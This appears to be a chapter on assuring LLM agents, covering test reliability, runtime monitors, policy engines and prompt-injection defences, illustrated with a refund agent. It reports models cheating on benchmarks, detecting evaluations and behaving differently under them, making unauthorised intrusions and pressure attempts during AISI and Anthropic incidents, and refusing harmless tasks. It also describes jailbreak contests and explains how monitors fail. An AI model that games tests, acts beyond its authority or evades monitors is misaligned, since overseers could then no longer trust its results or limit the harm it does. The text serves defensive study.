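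Automatic oracles also go wrong, sometimes badly. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity puzzles and audited 1,518 runs individually. With the standard instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when he counted only passes without cheating. Models had cheated by searching the web for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's own files. When he told them not to cheat and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

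Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton had similar trouble with GAIA. Their testing software had stored the correct answers in a directory that the agent could open, and agents sometimes went straight to websites with copies of the answers. For τ-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found marking errors in the other 24. Agents scored better on the corrected set, partly because they had lost marks on the faulty one for being confident about right answers.

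Testers who use another model to detect cheating must also establish how reliable that model is. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, but still describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every cheat it reported and gives a similar warning.

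Some records can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and rates 121 of them as severe. Nobody knows how many runs produced these reports, so they could come from a reliable technology in very wide use or an unreliable one in moderate use. The collection is more useful for finding out what goes wrong. A shop could read the 622 reports of destructive actions and add similar cases to its tests.

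### When someone chooses the inputs

The statistics so far apply to requests drawn at random. A dishonest customer keeps rewording a request until one version works. If one message in 100,000 would fool the agent, a random sample of 3,000 will almost certainly contain no such message, but a determined customer may find one in an evening.

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of breaking the most resistant model's safeguards within about 230 tries.

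But a single rate describes attacks poorly. The average entrant made more than 1,200 attempts. With an independent 2.8% chance each time, almost anybody who tried that often would have succeeded, yet only 1,179 people did. Either a minority made most of the attempts or success depended heavily on skill or, more likely, both. A shop's exposure therefore depends on who attacks it. It also depends on whether attackers share what they learn, because a message that works for one customer may work for many others. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study for a similar reason, and defined reliability as behaviour under natural variation and accidental faults.

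### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the model tested. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so a company that upgraded would probably have seen less cheating. But newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity tests in which models could attack targets outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

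Fixed code changes too, but a reviewer can compare the two versions line by line. If a programmer has changed only the text of an email, the evidence for the $100 limit still holds. The shop can't compare two models this way, so it can't tell which of its old results still apply to the new one. It has to treat them as evidence about a related system and start counting again.

Replacing the model limits what a track record can show. If the shop gets 20,000 requests a year and changes its model every six months, each model handles 10,000 requests before it is replaced. Even if employees check every request and find no failures, the record rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. The shop can't support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 this way, no matter how many years it operates.

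Models now change faster than that. AISI published its test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, and Gray Swan's results for GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Large vendors can collect 30,000 runs in minutes, but their customers' requests differ from the shop's. Before switching, the shop can replay saved conversations through the new model to compare the two quickly on familiar cases. It can also stay on an old model for as long as the vendor offers it, but it would then miss improvements such as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

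### Behaviour in tests and in use

Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that a model may do so without mentioning it. The clues can be trivial. In Princeton's GAIA tests, for example, the harness gave agents file paths that contained the benchmark's name.

Suppose a model detects a test with probability d and then behaves perfectly, but otherwise fails at a rate q. Testers will measure a failure rate of (1 − d)q. If d is 0.9, they will see one failure for every ten that the same number of real requests would produce. More testing makes the estimate more precise but no closer to q. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in the same way, but its engineers had written the test detection into the code, where investigators could find it.

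Evidence is growing that a model's assumptions about a test can change its behaviour. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that several studies have found models reasoning explicitly about how they will be graded. SEIKOURI's commentary *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an OpenAI experiment in which telling a model what a safety test was checking could move its score by 74 points. With effects that large, two careful testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they described the test to it differently.

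The error can also go in the other direction, when a model does things in a supposed test that it might not do elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Claude's harness described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system and the connection was real. It is therefore hard to say whether Claude would have carried out the attacks in ordinary work. Either way, the intrusions affected real organisations, so a belief that it was a test does little to excuse them.

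The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. A failure rate should count only runs in which the failure was possible. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because a model could attack outside computers only in runs that had internet access.

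The shop can avoid much of the problem by sampling real conversations. The inputs then match the operational profile, at least for now, and there is no separate test for the model to detect. In the first weeks, the shop can limit its losses by requiring an employee to approve each refund the agent proposes, as long as nothing in the model's input reveals this arrangement. This works for kettles because the shop can tolerate a few wrong refunds while it gathers evidence. Reading 3,000 conversations at three minutes each takes about 150 hours, and the shop has to repeat the work whenever it changes the model.

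## Limits enforced while the system runs

The shop doesn't need to retest its $100 limit when it changes the model. The limit is in fixed code that runs between the agent's request and the payment, so it holds for any model. The shop can move other rules into checkers like this one, and then it no longer has to read thousands of conversations to confirm that the agent follows them. How much the shop can rely on checkers depends on which rules they can enforce and what happens after they refuse a request.

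### The reference monitor

James Anderson proposed the reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data before the attempt can succeed. It must be tamper-proof, it must be the only way for programs to reach the data, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

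Whether the refund tool's checks qualify depends on the rest of the system. If the agent can edit the tool's code, it can tamper with the checks. If the agent holds the password for the payment service, or has a second tool that issues store credit unchecked, some payments never go through the refund tool's checks. The refund tool is a few pages long, so it easily meets the size requirement. Another language model doing the checking could not meet it, because nobody can analyse one completely.

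A reference monitor is a trusted component in the engineers' sense, so when the shop adds one, it relies on code that people can review and prove things about instead of on the model's weights. For some rules, such as a limit on the total refunded for an order, the monitor must also keep a record of earlier calls.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) what a monitor can achieve if its only power is to halt a run. Such a monitor sees the steps so far and the step about to happen, and either lets that step happen or stops the program. Schneider proved that every rule it can enforce is a safety property, which roughly means a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, every run that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, after which nothing can put it right. If P is the set of runs that obey the rule, then

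σ ∉ P ⇒ σ has a finite beginning τ such that no continuation of τ is in P

This follows because the monitor has to decide from τ alone. Halting a run that could still have obeyed the rule would be a mistake, but if the monitor waits for a definite violation, it may never act.

| Rule for the refund agent | Can a halting monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never refund an order before looking it up | Yes |
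| Never refund an order twice | Yes, if it remembers earlier refunds |
| Every customer who qualifies eventually gets a refund | No, because the refund may still come |
| Every refund has a confirmation email | No, because the email may still come |
| Fewer than one request in a thousand leads to an unwanted refund | No, because the rule is about many runs together |

The claim in the last row took 3,000 conversations to support. A monitor of this kind cannot replace that work, but it can reduce the damage when the agent gets a request wrong.

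Adding a five-day deadline turns the rule about eventual refunds into a safety property, because a run with no refund after five days has definitely broken it. The monitor still can't enforce the rule, since the deadline will pass even if it halts the agent. A halting monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, and not all of them.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives two rules for a phone company's support agent. A checker can enforce "never restore a line after a record has shown that its contract ended" by refusing the tool call, but it can't enforce "run a diagnostic after every repair", because refusing calls doesn't make an agent run a diagnostic. The first rule also depends on what the records show, so if they wrongly list an ended contract as active, the checker will let the agent restore the line.

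A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can also hold back actions and insert new ones, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton could enforce the shop's rule about confirmation emails. When the agent requests a refund, the monitor holds it until the agent also requests the email, then releases both. If the agent never requests the email, the customer gets neither, and the agent still hasn't broken the rule.

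Holding an action works only if the agent can carry on without its result. If the email has to quote the payment's reference number, the monitor has no number to give until it releases the payment. Inserting actions has a different limit. The monitor could pay every qualifying customer the agent forgets, but it would first have to work out who qualifies and who has asked, which is the agent's job.

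### A safe state to fall back to

Halting is a reasonable response if a stopped program does no harm, but a poor one in an aircraft. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), switches controllers instead. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft because it performs better, with a simple, verifiable one as backup. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used control laws from the older 747.

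The system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the aircraft safe. Let R be the set of states from which it can do so. The switching logic lets the complex controller take an action only if every state that might result is in R. If the aircraft starts in R, it therefore stays in R whatever the complex controller commands, by the same reasoning as for the refund routine's invariant. Bloomfield and Rushby's drone is safe for much the same reason, since a conventional system turns it back at the edge of its airspace.

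It is hard to say what belongs in R for an agent. Suppose a customer exchanges a cracked $62 kettle for an $80 model. The agent charges the $80, but a monitor stops it before it can refund the $62 or book the delivery. The customer has paid $142 and has only the cracked kettle. Stopping here isn't safe, but it may not be safe to let an agent that has just misbehaved finish the job.

When a transaction fails partway, a database rolls it back, so that either all the steps take effect or none do. The shop can do that with its own records. But it can't unsend an email, and it can undo a card payment only by making another payment, which can also fail. Passing the case to an employee is a more general fallback, but it is safe only if somebody picks up the case soon and the log shows which steps went through.

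The shop can also arrange the work so that an interruption does less harm. If the agent refunds the $62 first, an interruption at worst leaves the customer with a refund but no new kettle, which an employee can fix the next morning. Programmers can also write the whole exchange as one tool, so that the agent decides whether to start an exchange and fixed code completes or undoes it. This seems the best answer, but programmers can do it only for transactions they anticipate.

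### One refund through a policy engine

The shop's programmers wrote their checks into the refund tool by hand, but a policy engine is a general-purpose monitor that reads its rules from a separate policy and checks every tool call against them. The usual aim is least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs for its task. Progent, for example, expresses privileges as rules about tool names and arguments. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, calls this a genuine but narrow guarantee, because a call can satisfy every such rule while relying on outdated information.

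Other engines also remember what has happened. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe one that records which permissions earlier calls have used up. Their main example is an agent that may send one report to one address. Adapted to refunds, it would work like this:

1. Before the conversation starts, the shop installs the rules. The agent may attempt one refund, for at most $100, and the order number and amount must come from a particular lookup of the customer's eligible order. The engine keeps two lists of permissions, one for the customer and one for the shop, and a refund needs permission from both.
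2. The agent runs the lookup, which returns order 4417 and $62. The engine stores these values, records where they came from, and gives the agent labels that refer to them.
3. The agent requests a refund and gives the labels for the order and the amount.
4. The engine retrieves the stored values. It checks that both came from the lookup, that the order is the right one, that the amount is within the limit, and that each list still has a refund left.
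5. If every check passes, the engine deducts one refund from each list, and only then does the payment tool run. If any check fails, the tool never runs.

In this design, the agent can't turn $62 into $620 by mistyping it, because it never types the amount.

If the payment service times out after the deduction, the engine doesn't restore the permission, so it will refuse a second attempt. This protects the shop from paying twice, because a payment that appears to fail sometimes goes through. But it may leave the customer unpaid, so someone has to check whether the payment went through.

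Counting how often each permission is used can also have surprising effects when somebody changes the policy. Suppose an agent may refund order A once and order B once during a task, and the engine checks the permission for B first. The agent can refund A and then B. If a manager widens the permission for B to cover either order, the refund for A uses up that permission, and the refund for B fails because the only permission left is for A. The new policy also lets the agent refund A twice.

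Agenra can check whether a proposed policy change would break existing workflows before anyone installs it. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this with 51 policy changes, and the checks approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A change can pass the checks and still be a bad idea. For example, raising the limit from one refund to two breaks no workflow, but it lets the agent pay twice.

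The shop's written rules also have to be turned into a policy that the engine can apply. *NOMOS* (2026) does this with a language model and then checks the result separately, because the engine has no judgement and will apply a mistaken rule exactly as written.

### What the proofs cover

Agenra's checker is written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs about them. The checker in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is also written in Lean. Tether is for agents that type commands into a computer. A command's text is often not enough to tell what the command will do, so Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests while a tracing program records what it does. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and forwards the requests. Otherwise it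 discards both. This is close to what an edit automaton does, and it gives Tether a safe fallback for anything that hasn't yet left the machine.

Tether also tracks which files contain sensitive data, so it can allow an agent to upload a file but block the same command after the agent has copied a confidential inventory into that file.

| | Proved | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Agenra | An approved policy change keeps every declared workflow, even after failed calls | The Python code around the checker works; tools do only what they declare; calls come one at a time; the policy expresses what the shop meant |
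| Tether | Adding a permissive rule never cancels a refusal; a refused action leaves the security records unchanged; the test policy keeps seven stated guarantees in runs of any length | The recorded actions match what the command really did; the operating system, the tracing software and the Lean compiler work; people labelled the sensitive files correctly |

One of the seven guarantees is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working text, provided none was there at the start. This holds for every sequence of actions the policy allows, but it covers only the actions that Tether recorded. When Sistla and colleagues used another AI agent to attack the system, 40% of attacks succeeded against an early version and none against the third. The testing found gaps in the unproved part of the system that works out what a command did. The seL4 team likewise found defects only outside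 its proofs.

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the main test and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Most of those mistakes were understandable, because in 50 of the 74 runs the agent had edited a protected file that its task didn't mention.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor could assess 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because somebody would have to judge the content, as when an agent makes a harmful change to a file it is allowed to edit. They also refined the policy by trying drafts on benchmark runs, so the score shows that a policy can separate these attacks from ordinary work, but not how well it would do on new attacks.

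Even a low rate of false alarms is a burden when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with Tether's error rates would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack. An operator who sees that will be tempted to loosen the rules.

### Adding up risks or requiring every check

A checker with several tests has to combine their results, and some products add them up. Zabolotnii found an example in one vendor's documentation, where three risks have the weights 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the product acts only if the total reaches 0.6. Suppose the shop used these numbers to check whether an order is too old, too expensive or already refunded.

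| Problems with the order | Score | Score rule | Every check must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Pay | Pay |
| Already refunded | 0.25 | Pay | Refuse |
| Too expensive | 0.30 | Pay | Refuse |
| Too old | 0.45 | Pay | Refuse |
| Too expensive and already refunded | 0.55 | Pay | Refuse |
| Too old and already refunded | 0.70 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Too old and too expensive | 0.75 | Refuse | Refuse |
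| All three | 1.00 | Refuse | Refuse |

The score rule pays refunds in four cases where the shop's rules forbid it. An order scores zero on each test it passes, so passing two tests can make up for failing the third. Offsetting a failure this way makes no sense for a refund the shop has already paid, though it may be sensible when choosing a restaurant.

Changing the threshold can fix this. If each test gives a yes or no and can fail on its own, the two rules always agree exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. Any single failure then reaches the threshold. If the threshold is higher than some weight, an order that fails only that test gets through. The score is therefore safe once it no longer trades one risk against another. A strict rule is easier to read and harder to get wrong, and it can treat a missing result as a failure.

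Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 made-up file changes by a coding agent, half of which the checker should have stopped or sent for review. With the vendor's numbers, the score rule let through 80 of the 87 bad changes. The strict rule let through seven, and none after he improved its detectors using those same cases. A score rule with a well-chosen threshold gave the same results.

He then asked a model from another company to write 124 new cases without seeing the checker. The strict rule and the tuned score each let through 35 of the 79 bad ones. When he reviewed the 35, he put 19 down to faults in the test set-up, harmless placeholder passwords and changes that the detectors were never meant to catch. That left 16 misses out of 62, or about a quarter. The detectors had not recognised the problem in these cases, so no way of combining their outputs would have caught it. This result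 is more useful than the zero on his own cases because it shows how much a checker's record can depend on who wrote the tests.

A strict rule can refuse many good orders when its tests are unreliable. If ten independent tests each raise a false alarm on 2% of good orders, a rule that requires all ten to pass will refuse 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of them. The shop can be strict about age, price and earlier refunds because these are facts in a database. A guess that a customer sounds dishonest is better used to decide which employee looks at the case.

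### Language models as checkers

Some limits depend on facts that no database field records, such as whether a customer asked for a refund. Developers often use a second language model to approve or reject each proposed action in these cases. The second model doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the monitor completely, so trusting it requires the same kind of statistical evidence as trusting the agent.

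Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *The Verifier Tax* on 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations about flights and online shopping. They used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one design, the model acted directly. In the others, the same model also planned and then checked each action, with or without being given the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected action, but if the checker rejected three attempts in a row, the third went through anyway.

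The study counted a completed task as a safe success only if the agent followed every rule, such as the one about confirming a customer's identity.

| Model and tasks | No checker: all successes | No checker: safe successes | Checker with rules: all successes | Checker with rules: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, flights | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shopping | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
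| GLM-4-9B, flights | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shopping | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the study, checkers intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The study calls the added overhead the verifier tax. Designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, though the planning step accounted for part of the increase.

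Safe success was already rare without a checker, between 0% and 2.6%, and it rose slightly with one in three of the table's four rows, so the table doesn't suggest that checking made it rare. The rule about third attempts doesn't explain much either, because it applied in only 28 conversations. These agents mostly couldn't do the job within the rules, and a checker that can only reject actions doesn't give them the ability to do so.

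The 94% figure, for GPT-OSS-20B on the shopping tasks, is also hard to reconcile with the other results, because nearly every successful conversation there still broke a rule. The most common violation was using customer or order details that the model had made up. These are hard to spot from the conversation alone, so a checker that reads nothing else may have caught most of the violations it could recognise and missed the main one. Even if the figure is right, an agent that tries ten forbidden actions has a 46% chance of getting at least one past the checker, assuming an independent 94% chance of catching each. Fixed code that looks up the customer number in the database would catch every invented number that isn't in it.

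Dantas and colleagues treat the verifier tax as the most important result in their survey of 38 studies, but they grade the evidence for it as Very Low because nobody has repeated the study. That is the bottom of a four-step scale borrowed from medicine. Seven of the survey's nine main claims have the same grade, and the other two are Moderate. To explain the result, they suggest that blocked agents look for other unsafe routes. This explanation is less well founded than their caution about the evidence, because the agents rarely succeeded safely even when nothing blocked them.

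The survey also reports a more encouraging result from Agent-C, which steers the model while it is writing a tool call, so that it produces a permitted call instead of receiving a refusal. With GPT-5 on flight and shopping tasks, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This is also a single study, but it suggests that enforcing limits doesn't have to reduce task completion, at least with a more capable model and rules that code can check.

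Newer models make better checkers too. Sistla and colleagues ran Claude Code's automatic command reviewer, using Claude Sonnet 5, on the runs they had used to test Tether. It caught 91.6% of attacks and stopped 9.7% of harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's written policy, it caught 89.2% of attacks and stopped 3.5% of harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out the runs that Tether can't model, including some where a reviewer's judgement would help most.

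Several imperfect checkers together find more failures than one does. In Huang's study of 456 recorded conversations with a simulated phone company's support agent, the benchmark's own marking flagged 231 as failures. It passed a conversation in which the agent read that a contract had ended and restored the line anyway. Adding a rule checker raised the total flagged to 391. A check on whether the agent's reasons still held raised it to 401, and a monitor trained to predict failures raised it to 407.

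That left 49 runs without a flag, and Huang warns that they "are not evidence of compliance". Each method can detect only some kinds of violation, and no method had examined every requirement. A flag isn't proof of a violation either, since a monitor trained to give early warnings will raise some false alarms. If the shop's checker works and raises no flags all week, the shop knows that the agent broke none of the rules the checker can test, but not whether it followed the rules that nobody wrote down.

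### Ability and authority

In July 2026, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions without breaking through any barrier. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

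The agents worked inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from AISI's other systems, and none escaped. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended route, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed the exercise was fictional.

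The 10 in 122 is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because nine of the 10 runs came from Claude Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, distinguishes containment failures, in which an agent defeats a barrier, from authority failures, in which it uses access it already has for something outside its task. AISI's failure was an authority failure, because the internet access the agents needed for downloads also let them post messages and propose code changes. A stronger sandbox with the same internet access would not have prevented it.

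Least privilege narrows the gap between what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It had tightened internet access, added monitoring during the runs, reconsidered how it designs its tests, and been able to resume most of the paused tests by the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* on 1 October 2026.

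A shop can make the same mistake if its refund agent logs in to the order system with a general staff account. The agent can then refund any customer, although each conversation authorises it to deal with only one. Bhushan recommends narrowing authority each time one part of a system passes work to another, and never giving models long-lived passwords. The harness could obtain a pass that is valid for one customer's orders and expires in ten minutes, and attach it to each call after the policy check, so that the agent couldn't refund anyone else, whatever it decided to do.

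Narrower access doesn't help when the same action is right in one conversation and wrong in another. A $62 refund on order 4417 is correct if the customer asked for it and a mistake if she only wanted to know how to descale the kettle. The refund tool's checks return the same result both times because none of them depends on what she wanted. Unless the shop asks her to press a button before it pays, it is relying on the model to judge that correctly.

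## When input can change the plan

In the hand-written refund routine, a customer's input can only select one of the four prepared paths. With the refund agent, the input can change the plan itself. A customer might write, "My kettle arrived cracked, order 4417. Please pay the refund into my flatmate's account." The crack is information, but the model may treat the request about the account as a goal, even though nobody at the shop decided to allow refunds to other people's accounts.

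Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. The text can come from a customer, or from a web page, a supplier's invoice or a product review that the agent opens while working for someone else.

### SQL injection and its cure

Badly written fixed code has a similar weakness. Suppose the shop's website finds a customer's orders by inserting whatever she types into a database query:

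SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[typed text]'

If a customer types her address, she gets her own orders. If she types `x' OR 'a' = 'a`, her first quotation mark ends the address early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the query returns every customer's orders.

Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a placeholder and sends the typed text separately, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that websites now rarely have the flaw.

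A language model has no separate input for data. The harness can mark which text came from the shop and which from a customer, but the marks are tokens too, and the model predicts the next token from all of them together. Developers can train a model to give the shop's text priority, but this only makes it more likely to do so, whereas a parameterised query always keeps data separate from the command. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. This claim applies only to the model, and the code around it can still keep instructions and data apart.

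### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if someone can trick it into using its own authority for that person's purposes. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept a file of statistics. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler write there, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

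The compiler had both its user's authority and its own, with no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. The refund agent has the same problem, because it acts on a customer's request with the shop's authority to pay. A thief who broke into a customer's email account could ask the agent to send the refund to "my flatmate", and the agent would make a payment that the thief could not have made directly.

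Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability supplied by the user, who had none for the billing file. The short-lived pass for one customer's orders works much the same way. David C relays a rule for agents: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the refund agent reading a customer's message could do only what she could do herself, such as return her own orders for a refund to the card she used.

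This works well for a message with one author, but an office assistant that reads strangers' emails and then acts for its owner needs another method.

### Making the plan first

The programmer Simon Willison proposed one such method in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools, but it never reads outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. Ordinary code, called the controller, stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $VAR2. The privileged model can have the controller display $VAR2 without receiving its contents. The controller may pass an answer to the privileged model only if it can check that the answer is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories.

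*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea into the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs, which the shop could adapt as follows.

| Design | In the shop | What a hostile message can still do |
|---|---|---|
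| Action selector | The model picks one of a few prepared actions and never sees the result | Trigger the wrong prepared action |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside text | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and answers only yes or no; ordinary code collects the answers | Get a wrong answer about itself |
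| Two models | The privileged model plans and the quarantined model reads | Change the values the controller stores |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the message after the model has turned it into a database query | Influence the query |

The right-hand column shows why a fixed plan isn't enough. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can change the address, and the assistant will then follow the right plan but send the document to the wrong person. The paper's system, CaMeL, adds a check on where each value came from.

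### One refund through CaMeL

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks which values derive from which others, and checks a policy before each tool call.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so the shop has to treat the customer's message as data and supply the request itself. The request might be, "If this customer's message asks for a refund, refund the order." From that and the descriptions of the tools, the privileged model could write:

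```
message = read_message()
request = ask_quarantined("Refund wanted? Which order? Which account?", message)
if request.wants_refund:
    refund(request.order, request.account)
```

With the message about the cracked kettle, the run goes like this:

1. The interpreter fetches the message, stores it and tags it as coming from the customer.
2. The quarantined model reads the message and returns "yes", 4417 and the flatmate's account number, in the format the program requires. The interpreter gives these values the customer's tag too, because they derive from the message.
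3. The condition is true, so the interpreter reaches the refund line. The shop's policy allows payments only to accounts from its own payment records.
4. The account number has the customer's tag, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks an employee to approve it.

If the message had also included demands for refunds on ten other orders, it might have completely misled the quarantined model. But the program contains only one refund, and the model that wrote the program never received the message.

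A better program would take the account from the order record. The interpreter would still connect that account with the message, because the database found the record by an order number in the message. A policy that rejected everything the message had influenced would block every refund. The shop therefore needs a policy that accepts the account on record if the order belongs to the customer who sent the message.

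Because the plan is code, software can examine it before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates a plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every path through them. Unlike a halting monitor, CaMeLoT can enforce the rule that every refund has a confirmation email, because it checks beforehand that every path with a refund also reaches the line that sends the email. If one doesn't, the privileged model receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it includes loop repetitions that would never happen.

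The shop's programmers could have written this four-line plan by hand, and probably should for a task as regular as refunds. CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant whose user asks for something different every time.

### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office work, banking, travel and team messaging, along with hostile instructions planted in the data agents read. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided each setting's tools among several cooperating agents and ran the agents with and without CaMeL. They used no policies, so the results show the effect of fixed plans alone. Each attack rate comes from 949 runs.

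| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

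CaMeL nearly eliminated successful attacks, but it reduced the number of tasks completed by about half for the older GPT-4.1 and about a sixth for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Stronger models seem better at writing plans that anticipate what they will find.

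Other measurements of CaMeL on the original benchmark vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report a completion rate of 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which used an adapted version, reports that 29 of 97 tasks were completed and none of 629 attacks succeeded. Completion evidently depends heavily on the model and on how engineers connect CaMeL to the tools, so the shop would have to measure the completion rate on its own tasks.

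The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. One agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to another agent, which then treated that text as trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by making agents send instructions and data separately. After this change, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

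### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's tags are an example of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and carries them along as a program uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

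When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. Text that draws on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a delivery note, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a payment record, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. FIDES can then apply two rules before a tool call. The agent may base consequential actions only on trusted data, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it.

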